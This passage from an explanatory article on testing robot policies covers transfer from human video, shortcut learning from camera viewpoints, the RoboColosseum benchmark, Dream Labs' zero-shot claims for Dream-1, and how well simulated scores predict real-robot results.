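| Everything | 80% |
| Without the new arm's shelf runs | 60% |
| Without any arm's shelf runs | 35% |

The other arms' shelf runs add 25 points, the difference between the last two rows. The new arm's own shelf runs add another 20. The developer should replace the removed runs with unrelated ones. Otherwise, part of each difference could come from having less data.

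Pretraining a large model three times takes a lot of compute. A less demanding option is to fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, one with the source demonstrations of the target task and one without. Any leak from pretraining affects both copies, so it cannot create a difference between them by itself, but it can hide a difference if both copies already succeed nearly every time.

The tester should report everything the policy receives at test time, including robot descriptions, camera calibration, demonstrations and practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises every task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts ten new scenes. This is not a zero-shot test, because the model can learn from practice through its notes and code even if its weights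 don't change. DreamZero needed 30 minutes of "play" data from a new robot. If that data contains none of the test tasks, the result is few-shot for the robot but zero-shot for the tasks.

### Human video as the source domain

Filming people is much easier than steering robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tests whether π0.5 can learn new tasks from video of people. The source domain is a person with cameras on the head and wrists, and the target domain is a two-armed ARX robot. Software tracks the person's hands and computes a pose from the palm, middle finger and ring finger to stand in for the gripper's pose. It is hard to estimate how open a hand is, so the policy learns only from robot data when to close the gripper.

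For each target task, the researchers mixed human recordings of that task with an equal share of robot recordings of the most similar task available. For example, the robot recordings show eggs being put into cartons, but only the human recordings show eggs being sorted by colour.

| Target task | Human data | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new kitchen | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
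| Tidy a dresser in a new bedroom | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clear new kinds of object from a table | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the last two give the share of items the robot placed correctly. Each score comes from 20 to 40 trials, and at the low end of that range the smaller gains may not be statistically significant. A rise from 25% to 50% gives a p-value of about 0.19 in Fisher's exact test with 20 trials per policy, and about 0.04 with 40.

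Unlike in the two-by-two grid, the people in this design did not separately demonstrate the robot's proxy tasks. The correspondence has to come from the shared pose format, movements common to both tasks (sorting eggs includes picking them up), and pretraining.

To measure how much pretraining contributed, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with six starting models. The first was a vision-language model with no robot training. The next four were pretrained on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the available scene-task combinations from ARX robots, and the last was also trained on other kinds of robot. The researchers fine-tuned each model once with human data and once without, and measured transfer as the difference between the two scores.

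Human data did not help at 0 or 25% of pretraining. It gave large gains at 75 and 100%, and even larger gains when pretraining included other robots. The benefit was clearest in egg sorting. No robot recording contained sorting, so the policy without human data soon stopped improving as pretraining grew, while the policy with human data kept improving. Better general skill therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

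As with OmniAct's training arms, the experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the amount of data, since a larger share of the combinations probably also means more recordings. A useful control for egg sorting would be to film people using the opposite rule. If the robot then swapped the cartons too, that would show it was following the human data.

Kareer and colleagues think diverse pretraining leads the model to represent people and robots in the same way. When they plotted the model's internal codes in two dimensions, the human and robot codes formed separate groups without robot pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining increased. This is weaker evidence than an alignment score would be, because two groups of codes can overlap completely and still match the wrong states, as in the reflected corridor.

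They also compared human data with data from another robot. On the table-clearing task, 400 demonstrations from a UR5 arm helped the ARX robot in much the same way as the human data, though neither matched data from the ARX itself. On the egg-sorting and dresser tasks, human data was nearly as good as data from the target robot.

### When the viewpoint reveals the task

More data does not always improve transfer. Suppose one laboratory's dataset shows only cup stacking, filmed from the left, and another's shows only drawer opening, filmed from the right. A policy trained on both can infer the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. This is shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on something that predicts the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task.

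In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions that produce shortcut learning in Open X-Embodiment. They studied 27 of its datasets that developers often use for pretraining. Images within each dataset varied far less than in common computer-vision datasets, and the 27 datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap.

Their theory measures how much a task-irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a task-relevant factor u, such as the instruction. If two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no instructions, the normalised mutual information is

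Ī(u, v) = 4/(C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of u and v within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one instruction per dataset, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint determines the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions in each, C = 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

That fall overstates how much the extra variety helps. The viewpoint still identifies which dataset an image came from, which is one bit of information, and Ī falls only because that bit is compared with a larger total. Overlap between the datasets does reduce the information shared by the viewpoint and the instruction. If half of each dataset is one common task, the viewpoint provides only half a bit of information about the instruction on average.

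Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO. They built two training datasets, each pairing a different range of viewpoints with a different set of object positions, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When each dataset had little variety and the gap between the two was large, policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Adding variety or bringing the viewpoints closer together reduced this reliance and then allowed some successes. More object positions did not, however, help a policy without language input.

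More variety can also lower success rates. The researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint identified a single task. Success on the swapped pairs then fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small VLA model.

They then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras, using one task filmed by the first camera and another filmed by the second. When the cameras were swapped between tasks, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task it had been trained on with that camera. Adding demonstrations of a third task from both cameras raised success to 75% and stopped π0 from choosing the task based on the camera. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints instead raised success to 55%.

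The third task serves the same purpose as a proxy task in the two-by-two grid, because it appears in both domains and shows which images correspond across them. The result does not separate this effect from the benefit of more demonstrations. A matched control would add the same number of demonstrations of the two original tasks, each from its original camera.

Anyone testing a pretrained policy can use the same swap by giving the robot an instruction from one dataset in a scene that resembles another dataset, then recording which task it attempts.

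### RoboColosseum

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models on real robots in September and October 2026. They used a cheap SO-101 arm, a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and a G1 humanoid. On each robot, every policy gets the same cameras and uses the same command format, so a better camera cannot explain one policy's lead over another. But the interfaces differ between robots. The SO-101 takes six joint-position numbers, the Franka eight and the YAM pair fourteen.

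In the Open Track, an evaluator makes up a task from whatever is at hand. Two unnamed policies attempt it one after the other from the same starting arrangement, without any training for that task. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the ranking estimates an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task, with

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

A policy succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher. A task is more likely to be easy if both policies succeed at it, and more likely to be hard if both fail.

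The VLA models in this track had already trained on a dataset from the same kind of robot, so their scores are evidence of transfer to new tasks and places, but not to new bodies.

Across 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, no policy succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any task category. General-purpose models made more progress than VLA models in 394 of 901 head-to-head trials and less in 265. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLA models it was compared with, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less.

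In the Fine-tune Track, each VLA model is trained on 100 demonstrations of every test task on the test robot, then evaluated in 25 trials. A zero-shot test would withhold these demonstrations, so this track measures how well a model adapts. GR00T N1.7 had the highest success rate on the SO-101 (82.4%), and π0.5 had the highest on the Franka (84.0%) and the YAM pair (93.6%). No model completed any task on the humanoid.

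The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the Franka, a model called LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial and never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker 88% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the agreement between the four robots' rankings of the five models as weak, with a Kendall's W of 0.24. W is 1 when all rankings agree and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so this is no more agreement than chance would produce. The humanoid's ranking, which is based only on partial progress on failed tasks, accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the published scores give a W of 0.51, compared with an expected 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. With so few models, chance could still explain that difference.

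Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the changed rankings can't be attributed to the new body, because each robot also had its own five tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares results across bodies, with 18 real tasks on three two-armed robots. There too, it is necessary to check which tasks each robot attempted.

Open Track rankings also predicted Fine-tune rankings poorly. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLA models in the Open Track and best in the Fine-tune track. The two tracks used different tasks, starting checkpoints and scoring. The SO-101's Open Track ranking was also unstable. When the researchers randomly split the sites into two halves, both halves gave the same order for only 59% of model pairs, compared with about 85% for the Franka and the YAM pair.

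### Dream-1's zero-shot claim

In October 2026, Dream Labs, founded by the team behind DreamZero, released the policy Dream-1. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that Dream-1 can control unfamiliar two-armed robots with two-jaw grippers, on unfamiliar tasks, without fine-tuning or demonstrations from the robot. This is a stronger claim than DreamZero's, because DreamZero required 30 minutes of data.

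The announcement includes clips from 27 simulated robots, 21 clips of real robots and recordings from 12 partners' sites. The real robots include an 18-year-old PR2, and the tasks include folding a shirt and hanging up a mug. Dream Labs states that it used no data from the particular robots to produce these clips. That rules out the most direct form of data leakage, but a tester would still need the list of training robots to judge how much each body differs from those the policy was trained on.

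Auditing tasks is harder. DreamZero gets much of its knowledge from video, and if Dream-1 does too, a task "never shown" with robot actions may still have appeared in video of people. Testing a version pretrained without shirt-folding videos would show how much those videos matter.

Dream Labs discloses that the simulated clips are "picked rollouts". Such clips are evidence that a robot can do a task at least once, but they don't establish how often it succeeds. Labels such as "1 of 9" on the partners' clips seem to number the recordings and should not be read as scores.

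*机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives more detail on Dream-1. The policy receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras and outputs gripper poses, which each robot's own software turns into joint movements. This shared interface helps the policy transfer between robots. It also limits the policy, because Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm and may fail near obstacles or joint limits.

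The article reports an average task score of 59% in the company's evaluation. It does not give the number of trials or a breakdown by robot, so readers cannot tell whether the score is similar on familiar and unfamiliar bodies. The company sells fine-tuning for robots and tasks where zero-shot control is not good enough. The evidence supports the claim that Dream-1 can operate some new robots, but it is not yet enough to estimate how often Dream-1 will work on another new robot.

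### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Comparing policies on 27 robots usually requires simulation. Several groups have run the same policies in simulation and on real robots, and most report the Pearson correlation r between the two sets of scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that r does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80, 50 and 45% and simulated rates of 70, 40 and 42%. Then r is 0.98, even though the simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order.

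The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) detects such errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance difference among the pairs containing that policy that the simulator orders wrongly, then averages these values over all policies. Here the values are 0, 5 and 5 points, so the MMRV is about 3.3 points, or 0.033. It is small because the two misordered policies perform almost equally in reality.

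In published comparisons, results from simulated tests often agree closely with results from real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical world with a neural network that generates the robot's camera images. Across eight policies, its scores correlated at 0.989 with those from RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

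Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, although the simulator ranked all three policies correctly on both tasks. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high. The starting arrangements in that study came from the simulator's training range, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar arrangements.

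Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the set-up. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong correlation in six environments, with 20 real trials per policy in each. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, reports an average r of 0.911 for its own simulator and a value more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS. It also reports that PolaRiS does better if the policies first get a little training on simulated data from PolaRiS. A simulator's published correlation may therefore not hold for another laboratory's policies and tasks.

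Repeatedly changing a policy to raise its score in simulation is riskier than using that score to compare finished policies. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that even minor differences between simulation and reality can prevent gains in simulation from carrying over to the real world.

For a transfer test, the simulator has to predict how much performance drops when the domain changes. A simulator that scores every robot 10 points too low still predicts that drop correctly. But one that models the old arm well and the new arm's gripper badly could turn a real drop of 10 points into a simulated drop of 40, even if it ranks the policies perfectly on each arm. The tester should therefore validate the simulator on both arms, with at least a few real trials on each.

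### Whether scale makes small paired tests obsolete

One argument for scale is that large models are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now rank first and second on its index of robot policies. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the leading policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, but at this rate a careful comparison of small networks may be out of date before it is published.

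Results from small networks may also not apply to large ones. Watahiki and colleagues' alignment losses often helped networks trained from scratch, but π0.5 learned from human video without one once its pretraining was diverse enough. Someone choosing a robot for a warehouse would learn more from a thousand varied trials of the candidates than from maze experiments.

Large models need controlled tests because their success has more possible causes. A high score could come from transfer, from pretraining data that already covered the test conditions, from a shared interface or from a helpful wrist camera. RoboColosseum's thousands of trials could not separate the effect of the body from the effect of the task. Ai and colleagues argue that controlled comparisons are needed to show which differences a policy can handle and where transfer fails. More data alone would not have revealed the shortcut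 in Xing and colleagues' experiment, where adding viewpoints in the wrong way reduced success to zero.

The second case is stronger for claims about transfer. Even Kareer and colleagues' evidence for the benefits of scale comes from a paired test, repeated at six levels of pretraining. The paired design works just as well with large networks as with small ones, which may become obsolete for testing.

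A benchmark like RoboColosseum could include such a test. It would use the same five tasks on all three types of arm, for 15 combinations of robot and task. For each combination, the researchers would fine-tune one copy of the model on the test robot's other four tasks, and a second copy on the same data plus the other robots' demonstrations of the target task. With 25 trials per copy, the test would take 750 trials per model, compared with the 500 planned in the current Fine-tune Track.
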